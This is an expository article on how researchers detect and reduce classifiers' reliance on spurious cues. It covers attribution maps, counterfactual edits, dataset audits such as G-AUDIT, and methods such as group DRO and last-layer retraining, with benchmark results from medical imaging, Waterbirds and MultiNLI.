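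When a classifier predicts a mutation from the texture in a picture of a tumour, the relevant question is whether the mutation also produces that texture in other patients and on slides from other laboratories. Testing whether the label depends on the texture does not settle the matter, because altering the texture, or any other visible sign of the disease, in the picture cannot change whether the patient has the mutation. This test suits reviews better because people label a review by reading its text, so changing a word can change the correct label.

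## How can one find out what a classifier relies on?

To judge whether a classifier's evidence is sound, researchers must first find out what that evidence is. They score the parts of an input by how much they contribute to the output, or edit the input and see whether the output changes. They can also look for risky cues in the data before training. Language models can state reasons for their answers, but these may not be the real ones. Accuracy on a held-out test does not reveal what a classifier relies on. A partial-input baseline measures the clues in a dataset, and a sufficient input subset is enough to produce an answer, but neither shows what a network uses when it has the whole input.

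### Scoring the parts of an input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which produces an attribution map for any classifier from its outputs alone. A large network is too complicated to summarise as a whole, so LIME only approximates how it behaves near one particular input:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in a picture they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
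2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing. In a picture, the missing patches turn grey.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the answer in question.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
5. Select a small number of parts, $K$, and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which of these parts are present.
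6. Show the user the parts with the largest weights in the linear model.

Let $f(z)$ be the classifier's probability for the copy $z$, and let $z'$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy still has. LIME looks for weights $w$, at most $K$ of them different from zero, that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

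where $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original $x$, and $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.

Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for a whole picture, 0.8 without the animal, 0.1 without the snow and 0 without either. Weights of 0.8 for the snow and 0.1 for the animal reproduce all four numbers, so the map highlights the snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten words in any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, a kind of classifier in which changing a single word often has no effect.

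The wolf and husky example comes from their experiment on whether such maps help people notice a bad classifier. They deliberately made the classifier bad by training it on only 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a classifier.

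The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw LIME's maps for the same pictures and answered again.

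| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps seem to have helped, but this was an easy test, since snow is simple to see and name, and 12 students had already suspected it. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without maps, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice.

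LIME also exposed an accidental fault in a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier labelled 94% of the held-out messages correctly, but LIME's maps highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier without many of these words and tested both on web pages about the two subjects.

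| Classifier | Held-out messages | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The wrong classifier scored higher on the held-out test, but crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning usually picked the right one after comparing the two classifiers' explanations for six messages.

Inspecting maps one by one takes a long time, and a cue that affects only some of the pictures is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search in 2019. Their maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. The method then shrinks the maps to a low resolution and groups similar ones into clusters, which a person inspects (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026, *Discovery and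 Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*).

The best-known discovery concerned a classifier that recognised horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset carried a source tag, a line of text giving the photograph's origin, and the maps for these pictures highlighted the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. These two edits established that the classifier used the tag, which the clustering had only drawn attention to.

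Achara and colleagues go further and compare the maps of three networks. One is the network under audit. Another predicts an attribute that the auditor suspects, such as the patient's sex. The last does the same task as the audited network, but its training data are roughly balanced for that attribute. For each picture, the researchers rank the squares of a grid by their importance to each network, which gives the lists $u$, $v$ and $w$ respectively. They subtract from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear function of $w$ can predict, and correlate the remainders:

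$$\rho = \text{corr}\big(r_{u\mid w},\; r_{v\mid w}\big).$$

A high $\rho$ means that the audited network gives weight to the same parts of a picture as the network that predicts the attribute, beyond what the task itself explains. The researchers then group pictures with similar patterns. Within datasets such as Waterbirds and CelebA, they found several patterns with different error rates, which a single average map would have merged. The method works only if the auditor already has an attribute in mind.

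### What attribution maps miss

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help an auditor who does not know what to look for. They added artificial cues to training pictures, so they knew which networks relied on which cue. Attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation did not reliably reveal a cue that the auditor did not already suspect, especially one with no visible outline, such as a blurred background. The maps could also suggest that a network relied on a cue when it did not.

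A map that highlights regions of a picture cannot easily show that a classifier relies on a property of the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Every patch is sepia, so no selection of patches explains the answer. The traces that hospitals leave throughout an X-ray are hard to show for the same reason.

Chest X-rays allow a stricter check of the maps, because radiologists can outline where a disease is visible. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that seven widely used methods consistently did worse than radiologists at locating signs of ten common conditions. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports a similar gap for 520 findings from Stanford Hospital. The map's most highlighted point fell inside the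 radiologists' outline for 57.5% of the findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point, 88.8% of their marks fell inside the outline.

A miss can mean that the network used evidence outside the diseased area, or that it used the diseased area but the map didn't show it. One can tell which by covering parts of the image, but not by comparing the map with radiologists' outlines.

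Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested vision-language models, which receive an image and a question and answer in words, on X-rays. They covered small patches of each X-ray and recorded which ones changed the model's answer. They then compared these patches with the model's attention map, which shows how much weight the model gives to each region in its internal calculations. In three versions of MedGemma and in Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, regions with more attention tended to matter slightly less to the answer, with correlations from −0.05 to −0.17.

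Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Its map could not explain much, because hardly any part of the image affected the answer.

A map can also agree with a radiologist without depending on the image. Suppose a disease appears at the base of the right lung in 80% of patients. A fixed template that always highlights this place is right 80% of the time, so a score of 80% is no evidence that the model located the disease in the image. The other 20% of patients are more informative, because the template is wrong for all of them.

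Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad made this comparison in a 2026 audit of four models, described in the Russian news report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"). They compared the models' attention maps with radiologists' markings in three public datasets and a further group of patients with collapsed lungs. On typical cases, the maps were no more accurate than simple templates made from the average position of each finding. Only atypical cases, where the finding differed clearly from the average, showed that the maps from MAIRA-2 and MedGemma followed the actual image. These cases did not show the same for the two versions of LLaVA.

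The result for typical cases means that a good average score on ordinary X-rays is weak evidence that a map is based on the image. It does not prove that the models ignored those images, because the template is already nearly right for them and leaves little room for improvement.

An expert's approval cannot reliably replace such a score, because a map can seem plausible without showing what the model used. In a parallel study of 124 cases, radiologists' judgments of the maps differed from the automatic measure, and a broad map that made clinical sense could convince them more than a closer match.

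In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness when they tested how well language models that accept images can locate disease on chest X-rays. GPT-4 did well on conditions that always appear in the same place but struggled with those whose position varies, so its answers may also have relied partly on general knowledge of anatomy.

### Changing the input

Removing the tag from a horse picture is a counterfactual edit, a change to one property of an input with the rest held fixed. It gives more direct evidence than an attribution map because the tester sees how the classifier responds to the change. LIME also alters its inputs, but its altered copies, like other masked pictures, may differ too much from the classifier's training data for a fair test. A good edit produces an input that could have occurred naturally.

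The tester must also know the correct label after the edit. Deleting "not" can change that label. Rewriting "The shop is not open" as "The shop is closed" removes the negation but keeps the meaning, so the classifier's answer should stay the same. If the answer changes, the classifier was relying on the negation itself.

Someone still has to think of the property to edit. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this step in UNMASK, the method behind their finding that BERT's answers depend on nine of ten surface patterns in MultiNLI. It works as follows:

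1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. For each pattern it writes a short piece of code that returns "true" or "false" for any text. The code might check whether the hypothesis contains "never".
2. Another language model compares the code with its description and its results on the examples, and the first model rewrites any code that is wrong. Further steps remove duplicates.
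3. The code runs on the training data, and a statistical test selects the patterns that occur with one label more often than chance would explain. A pattern must pass this test on two separate parts of the data.
4. The method then looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it usually accompanies. A pattern goes forward only if the classifier predicts the usual label for these examples more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
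5. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a model from a different company, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. GPT-4o tries again if either check fails.
6. The classifier receives both versions, and the method measures how the edit changes the probability of the usual label.

For an example $x$, its edited version $x^{\text{cf}}$ and the usual label $y_k$, the change is

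$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x^{\text{cf}}) - p(y_k \mid x).$$

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the pattern if the average $\Delta p$ is significantly below zero and the drop is larger than three percentage points.

The edits are necessary because a classifier may not use a correlation in the data, even a strong one. The only MultiNLI pattern that neither BERT nor RoBERTa used is "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of contradiction are 10 times as high with this pattern as without it. If a third of the pairs without it are contradictions, about 83% of the pairs with it are.

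On the CivilComments data, the search found ten patterns associated with a label. Six contained identity terms and together covered six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". A simpler search for the ten single words most associated with a label returned only insults, so it would not have led a developer to the problem with identity terms.

Reviews provided a check on the method, because words of praise and criticism correlate strongly with the label but are legitimate evidence. In two review datasets, 13 patterns had enough examples for the editing test. None had a significant effect on BERT, and the average change in each dataset was under one percentage point.

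BERT may still rely on words of praise. To keep a review favourable, an edit that removes "wonderful" must add something equally favourable, which gives BERT new evidence for the same answer. The result shows only that BERT did not depend on those particular words when the meaning stayed the same.

In an audit of 100 edits that had passed the automatic checks, 6 did not preserve the correct label. If 6% of all the edits change the label, even a perfect classifier could show an average drop of up to six percentage points, twice the threshold. Faulty edits could therefore explain a small effect in the NLI results, although the near-zero changes on reviews suggest that they were not a problem there.

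UNMASK also cannot find cues, such as topic or writing style, that nobody can express as a simple rule about the text. Without a trained classifier, only its first three steps can run. Ravuru and Srivastava applied these steps to RewardBench2, a collection in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. In one part of the collection, the patterns most associated with rejected answers mainly concerned length and formatting. These patterns are in the data, and a model trained on the data might or might not use them.

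### Auditing the data before training

Developers can still use such facts to decide where to look. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT for medical data. It examines every attribute that a dataset records, such as the patient's age or the year of the image. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) rank the attributes by their utility, meaning how much they reveal about the label, and their detectability, meaning how well a network can recover them from the input.

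An attribute can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and the classifier can detect it in the input. The name of the hospital may predict pneumonia, but an image classifier cannot use it if the X-rays contain no trace of the hospital. Even when a network can recognise the hospital, this does not help it predict pneumonia if the disease is equally common at every hospital.

For an attribute $A$, a label $Y$ and a network's prediction $\hat A$ of the attribute, the measures are

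$$\text{utility} = I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid A), \qquad \text{detectability} = I(A;\hat A).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance agreement and rescales the utility so that a perfect match scores 1. In the collection of cows and camels, where the background matches the animal 95% of the time, the background's utility before the adjustment for chance is 0.71.

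Measuring utility requires only a table of attributes and labels. To measure detectability, the researchers split the data into parts, train a network on all but one of them to predict the attribute, and test it on the remaining part. They repeat this until every example has a prediction from a network that never trained on it.

The label can distort this measure. If melanomas are more common in older patients, a network can to some extent predict a patient's age by recognising the melanoma, even if the picture contains no other sign of age. The researchers therefore train separate networks on the malignant and the benign cases.

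They do not separate the examples when the label is a consequence of the input, because separating them can create an association that does not otherwise exist. Suppose injury and disease are unrelated but both can cause death. Among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had a disease, so an analysis of the deaths alone would link the two.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

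| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, yet a network could still recover the original height. Height can indicate the type of camera or the clinic, and either may leave traces in the image. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a dataset from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology practice that used different cameras, so a classifier could use the camera as a cue, as with the scanners for tumour slides.

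An attribute with two equally common values has a utility of about 0.05 if it matches an evenly split label 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To find out how much harm such a weak association could do, the researchers added an artificial mark that a network could always detect, and varied its utility in the training data. They tested the network on pictures in which the mark always indicated the wrong answer. When the mark had the same utility as the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect and their association with the label seldom reverses completely.

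When the task was to recognise language in medical records that stigmatises patients, the method identified an attribute that an audit of race and sex would have missed, the doctor's specialty. For two of the three types of language, specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Reliance on specialty could still affect some groups more than others, since all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

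An attribute with a high rank may still be relevant. Drenkow and colleagues also examined the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients to see what might predict death. Ventilator use and a missing temperature reading were both easy to detect. Ventilator use may be a reasonable sign of severe illness, while a missing reading may reflect how a hospital keeps its records. The researchers accept that experts have to decide which attributes are legitimate.

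It also does not prove that a network will use the attribute. In the intensive-care data, detectability correlated strongly (0.75 to 0.92) with how easily the researchers could recover an attribute from the internal features of a network trained to predict death. But a network can encode an attribute without basing its answer on it. *Data AUDIT* (2023), a forerunner of G-AUDIT, provides better evidence that the approach works. For that study, researchers deliberately added artefacts to images and trained hundreds of models. The paper reports that the method reliably identified even nearly imperceptible artefacts that biased the models.

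G-AUDIT can rank only attributes that somebody has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have found the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs automatically, but this would require a record of which patients had a drain. The method also measures attributes one at a time, so it would give no utility to two attributes that predict the label only in combination, like the code words that Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber added to premises and hypotheses.

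### Two networks, one using noise

An audit of the data also cannot tell which of several available signals a particular network will use. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* reports on a 2026 study at Case Western Reserve University of two networks that analysed X-ray diffraction data. Scientists use X-ray diffraction to study the structure of crystals. Layers of atoms a distance $d$ apart reflect X-rays of wavelength $\lambda$ strongly only at angles $\theta$ for which

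$$n\lambda = 2d\sin\theta,$$

where $n$ is a whole number. A diffractogram plots the strength of the reflected rays against the angle. The positions of its peaks reveal the distances between the layers, while the stretches between the peaks consist largely of background and noise.

The researchers trained both networks on 250 experimental diffractograms and found that only one used the relevant physical signals, while the other achieved high accuracy using noise. Noise can predict the right answer if, for example, different materials went through the instrument on different days or with different settings, but that pattern may disappear in another laboratory.

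A counterfactual edit could test any network of this kind. The tester would keep the peaks of one diffractogram and replace the stretches between them with those from another material's diffractogram, measured in the same way. The output should barely change if the network uses the peaks, but should shift towards the other material if it uses the noise.

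## Can reliance on the wrong cue be removed?

Methods for removing reliance on a cue differ mainly in what the developer has to know about the cue. Some require a record of the cue for every training example, others require one only for a small set, and a few work without anyone naming the cue. Researchers usually judge these methods by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, and by how much they lower average accuracy.

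### Training with group labels

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual benchmark, Waterbirds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from land birds. The researchers pasted each bird onto a background of water or land, usually the one that matched its type. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Because the researchers chose the backgrounds, they know every picture's group, which is its combination of bird type and background.

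The simplest way to use group labels is to sample every group equally often. In the collection of cows and camels, this would raise cows on sand from 2.5% to 25% of the examples, and the background would no longer predict the animal. But equal sampling does not adjust for how hard each group is to learn.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It looks for the network settings $\theta$ that solve

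$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_g$ is the average over the training examples in group $g$. An earlier algorithm trained on the worst group alone at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found that this could be unstable. Their version gives each group a weight $q_g$ and changes the weights gradually. For each training example $(x,y)$ from a group $g$:

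1. Compute the loss $\ell$ on the example.
2. Increase the weight of its group, $q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell}$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network in proportion to the group's weight, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the group weights and the network change. Suppose a network follows the grass rule, so its loss is 1 for cows on sand and camels on grass, and 0 for the other two groups. If all four group weights start at 0.25 and $\eta_q$ is 0.1, then after ten examples from each group, the two unusual groups each have a weight of 0.37 and the other two each have 0.13.

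Fixed group weights cannot always replace this procedure. Suppose there are two groups and three possible rules. The first rule has a loss of 0.6 on both groups, the second has a loss of 0 on group A and 1 on group B, and the third has the reverse. The first rule has the lowest worst-group loss. But whatever weights the developer gives the groups, the second or third rule has a weighted average loss of 0.5 or less, so training on that average never selects the first. Sagawa and colleagues give an example of this kind and prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex, which it is not for deep networks.

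If a network can memorise its training data, the loss is close to zero in every group, which leaves little for group DRO to reduce. With standard settings, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. On Waterbirds it was 76.9%, higher than the 60.0% with ordinary training, although the paper describes the two methods as performing similarly.

The researchers therefore made memorisation harder, either by stopping training early or by adding a strong penalty on large weights. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO but only 21.3% for ordinary training. When a network cannot fit every example, ordinary training fits the rare ones poorly because they add least to the average loss.

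Networks overfit small groups more, so a further adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for a group of 3,500 pictures. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The next table compares the methods after the researchers tuned each one. For MultiNLI, the groups combine the label with whether the hypothesis contains a negation.

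| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA, average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI, average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Equal sampling achieved most of that gain on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, it lowered both average and worst-group accuracy, apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group, which consists of entailed hypotheses containing a negation.

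### Retraining only the last layer

Labelling the cue in every example is expensive. In 2023, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting, also called last-layer retraining, which needs group labels only for a small set. Delzer and Bender describe the procedure:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the skewed data.
2. Assemble a small set with the same number of examples from each group, preferably examples that the network has not trained on.
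3. Freeze every layer except the last.
4. Train the last layer on the balanced set for a few epochs (passes through the set).

The method assumes that the network has learned the intended signal but gives it too little weight. This fits with Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that the last layer accounts for most of the "forgetting" of the signal, and with the XOR simulations, in which separate units learned the signal and the cue. In the two-weight model of training, a balanced set removes the cue's advantage at once. The cue is right half the time, so the average of $y\,x_c$ is $0.5 \times 5 - 0.5 \times 5 = 0$, and the first step from zero gives the cue no weight.

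Kirichenko and colleagues used a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data and got results similar to group DRO's. But the smallest group limits how large a balanced set can be. The cow and camel collection has only 25 pictures in each of its rare groups, so a balanced set could contain at most 100 of its 1,000 pictures.

### Training without group labels

Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) uses a network's mistakes in place of group labels. The developer trains a first network, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network with more weight on those examples. This works if the first network learns the cue before the signal, so that its mistakes are mostly examples in which the two conflict.

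Suppose the first network has learned the grass rule by the time its training stops. It then misclassifies only the 50 animals on unusual backgrounds. If each of these pictures counts 19 times in the second round, together they count as much as the other 950, and the background no longer predicts the animal.

Suppose the first network learned the shape instead and makes random mistakes on 10% of the pictures in every group. Of its 100 mistakes, 95 show animals on their usual background. With the same weight of 19, pictures with unusual backgrounds make up 5% of the weighted total, the same share as before weighting, so the second round does nothing to discourage reliance on the background. It also gives more weight to any mislabelled pictures, since a good network will seem to get those wrong.

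The method also depends on when the first network stops training. In the two-weight model, the mistakes after one step are exactly the conflicting examples, but after 24 steps there are no mistakes. The developer has to choose when to stop the first network and how much weight to add to the examples it gets wrong, and can check those choices properly only with group labels for at least some validation examples. Average accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide because it can fall when the method works.

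For text, developers can ask people to write the missing examples. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had crowd workers change film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment. Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "horror" and 70 of them are unfavourable. If workers reverse all 100 but leave "horror" in place, 100 of the resulting 200 reviews are favourable, so the word no longer helps predict sentiment. The same is true of every other property the workers leave unchanged, including those nobody suspected.

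In their experiments, classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the rewritten ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both kinds did slightly worse on each than a classifier trained only on that kind. The main expense is rewriting the reviews. Rewriting can also introduce new patterns that a classifier may learn, as Niven and Kao suspected when their negated arguments raised BERT's score.

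### A test with few exceptions

Most published tests of these methods use datasets with hundreds of exceptions or more in training or validation. Delzer and Bender tested what happens when there are only a few, as may be the case in medicine. They used five image datasets:

- **Squares**, artificial pictures in which the label is the brightness of a small square and the cue is the brightness of the background.
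- **CelebA Smiling**, in which the cue is the opacity of an added watermark.
- **CelebA Blond**, in which the cue is the person's gender.
- **Camelyon17**, microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer, in which the cue is the colour cast of each of two hospitals.
- **Follicles**, microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, in which the cue is the follicle's size.

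For each of the first four datasets, the researchers built two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the label in 98% of the pictures. In the asymmetric version, the cue is evenly split in one class and has the same value in 98% of the other. Each rare group has eight training and two validation pictures. Follicles has 1,507 pictures, and they kept its natural imbalance.

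They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and then tried to correct it with last-layer retraining, group DRO and three newer methods. Two of these start by finding the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue. If $a$ is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a picture, $v$ is this direction (with length 1) and $\bar a$ is the average for pictures without the cue, the projection method replaces $a$ with

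$$a - v\,\big(v\cdot(a-\bar a)\big),$$

which gives every picture the same value along $v$. The sensitivity penalty leaves the features as they are and adds a term to the loss that grows when the output responds to changes along $v$.

The remaining method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, does for pictures what rewritten reviews do for text. A generator edits each picture until the network classifies it differently. A teacher then decides whether the correct label has changed. If it hasn't, the network must have responded to something irrelevant, and the edited picture is added to the training data with its original label.

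The table gives the average of the four group accuracies on the test pictures. All the methods had the correct group labels except the one with counterfactual pictures, which uses no group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Counterfactual pictures | Sensitivity penalty | Projection | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
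| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
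| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

Counterfactual pictures did best in six of the nine cases and gained 19 points on average, compared with 14 for the sensitivity penalty, 11 for projection, 7 for group DRO and 4 for last-layer retraining. They came first on worst-group accuracy in only four cases. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, they lowered that accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers could not explain the drop.

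The weak result for last-layer retraining is due more to the test conditions than to the method. Delzer and Bender gave it no new pictures, so that all methods were treated alike. On every dataset except Follicles, it therefore retrained on 32 pictures that the network had already seen. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no loss to reduce. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 pictures and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, the method gained 10 points.

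Group DRO had a similar disadvantage. Developers normally use it to train a network from the start, but here it had to correct an already trained network whose training loss was often close to zero. On the symmetric Squares it also made the network less accurate on the common groups.

The winning method's teacher, a substitute for a human expert, was a network trained on a balanced version of the data. This gave the method information about the exceptions that was not in the 1,000 pictures and that the other methods lacked. Delzer and Bender had both worked on the winning method before, and they did not test Just Train Twice. Their ranking is therefore less secure than their finding that group DRO and last-layer retraining lose much of their effect when exceptions are scarce.

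Settings were also hard to choose because a rare group could have only two validation pictures. One picture then changes the group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over the four groups by 12.5. A network that is right half the time on such a group has a one in four chance of getting both pictures right. If a developer tries 20 settings that each have this chance independently, at least one will almost certainly get both right by luck. On the asymmetric CelebA Blond, the projection worked best at the sixth layer on the test pictures, but at the first layer on the validation pictures.

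Even this requires knowing the groups. The researchers tried to find them by clustering attribution maps, but the result was reliable only for Squares. On the symmetric CelebA Smiling, only 20% of the pictures assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

A method's rank can change completely from one dataset to another. Last-layer retraining was the best method on the asymmetric Camelyon17 and the worst on both versions of Squares. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one established benchmark did poorly on another. They concluded that some of the benchmarks do not meaningfully measure a method's performance, and advised developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

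A method's apparent benefit on a single benchmark can also vary widely with the training settings. In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on Waterbirds was 63.7% after tuning, 60.0% with standard settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on weights and 6.7% when training stopped early. Group DRO appears to gain 79 points in the comparison with early stopping but 28 when both methods are tuned. The smaller figure is fairer, because a developer who used ordinary training would not choose settings that make it fail.

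### When the cue is always right

Methods that reweight existing examples cannot help if the cue and the label always agree in the training data. If every waterbird is on water and every land bird is on land, two of the four groups are empty. A rule based on the background has zero loss in both remaining groups, so its total loss is zero however they are weighted. Group DRO has no exceptions to emphasise, and nobody can assemble a balanced set from the data. Just Train Twice would have no mistakes to collect if its first network learned the background.

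Something other than the training labels has to tell the network which feature to use. Counterfactual pictures can do this because the teacher knows the correct answer. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe a method called reliance shaping, which specifies what the network should ignore as a direction in its own features. They tested it on a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds, all on the usual background for their class:

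1. Give the network 64 other birds, each on both backgrounds, without saying which are waterbirds.
2. For each bird, subtract the network's features for the picture on land from those for the picture on water.
3. Average the differences and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction $v$ in which the features change with the background.
4. Train the network on the skewed data with a penalty for responding to changes along $v$.
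5. Recalculate $v$ every 100 steps.

In its simplest form, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary loss, $z$ the features, $s(z)$ the score for a class and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets measures how much the score changes when the features move slightly along $v$. It is a close relative of the sensitivity penalty that Delzer and Bender tested.

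In the two-weight model with a cue that is always right, $v$ points along the cue, so the penalty is $\lambda w_c^2$. A strong penalty keeps the cue's weight near zero, so the network can reduce its loss only by using the signal.

Fel and colleagues applied several versions of the penalty to the last feature layer of DINOv2, a pretrained general-purpose image network. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% with ordinary training to between 93% and 97.7%. Average accuracy on any mix of backgrounds must be at least as high as worst-group accuracy, so on a test with only the usual backgrounds, the penalty can have lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 to 7 points, depending on the version.

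The researchers had to recalculate $v$ because training can move the information about the background to a direction that the penalty doesn't affect, as happened when they kept the original direction. When they recalculated $v$ every 50 steps, the penalty remained effective and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%.

The method used to find the direction also affects accuracy. In an experiment with fixed features, the average difference gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while a direction from a classifier trained to detect the background gave about 80%. The direction that best detects a property may differ from the direction in which the features change when that property changes.

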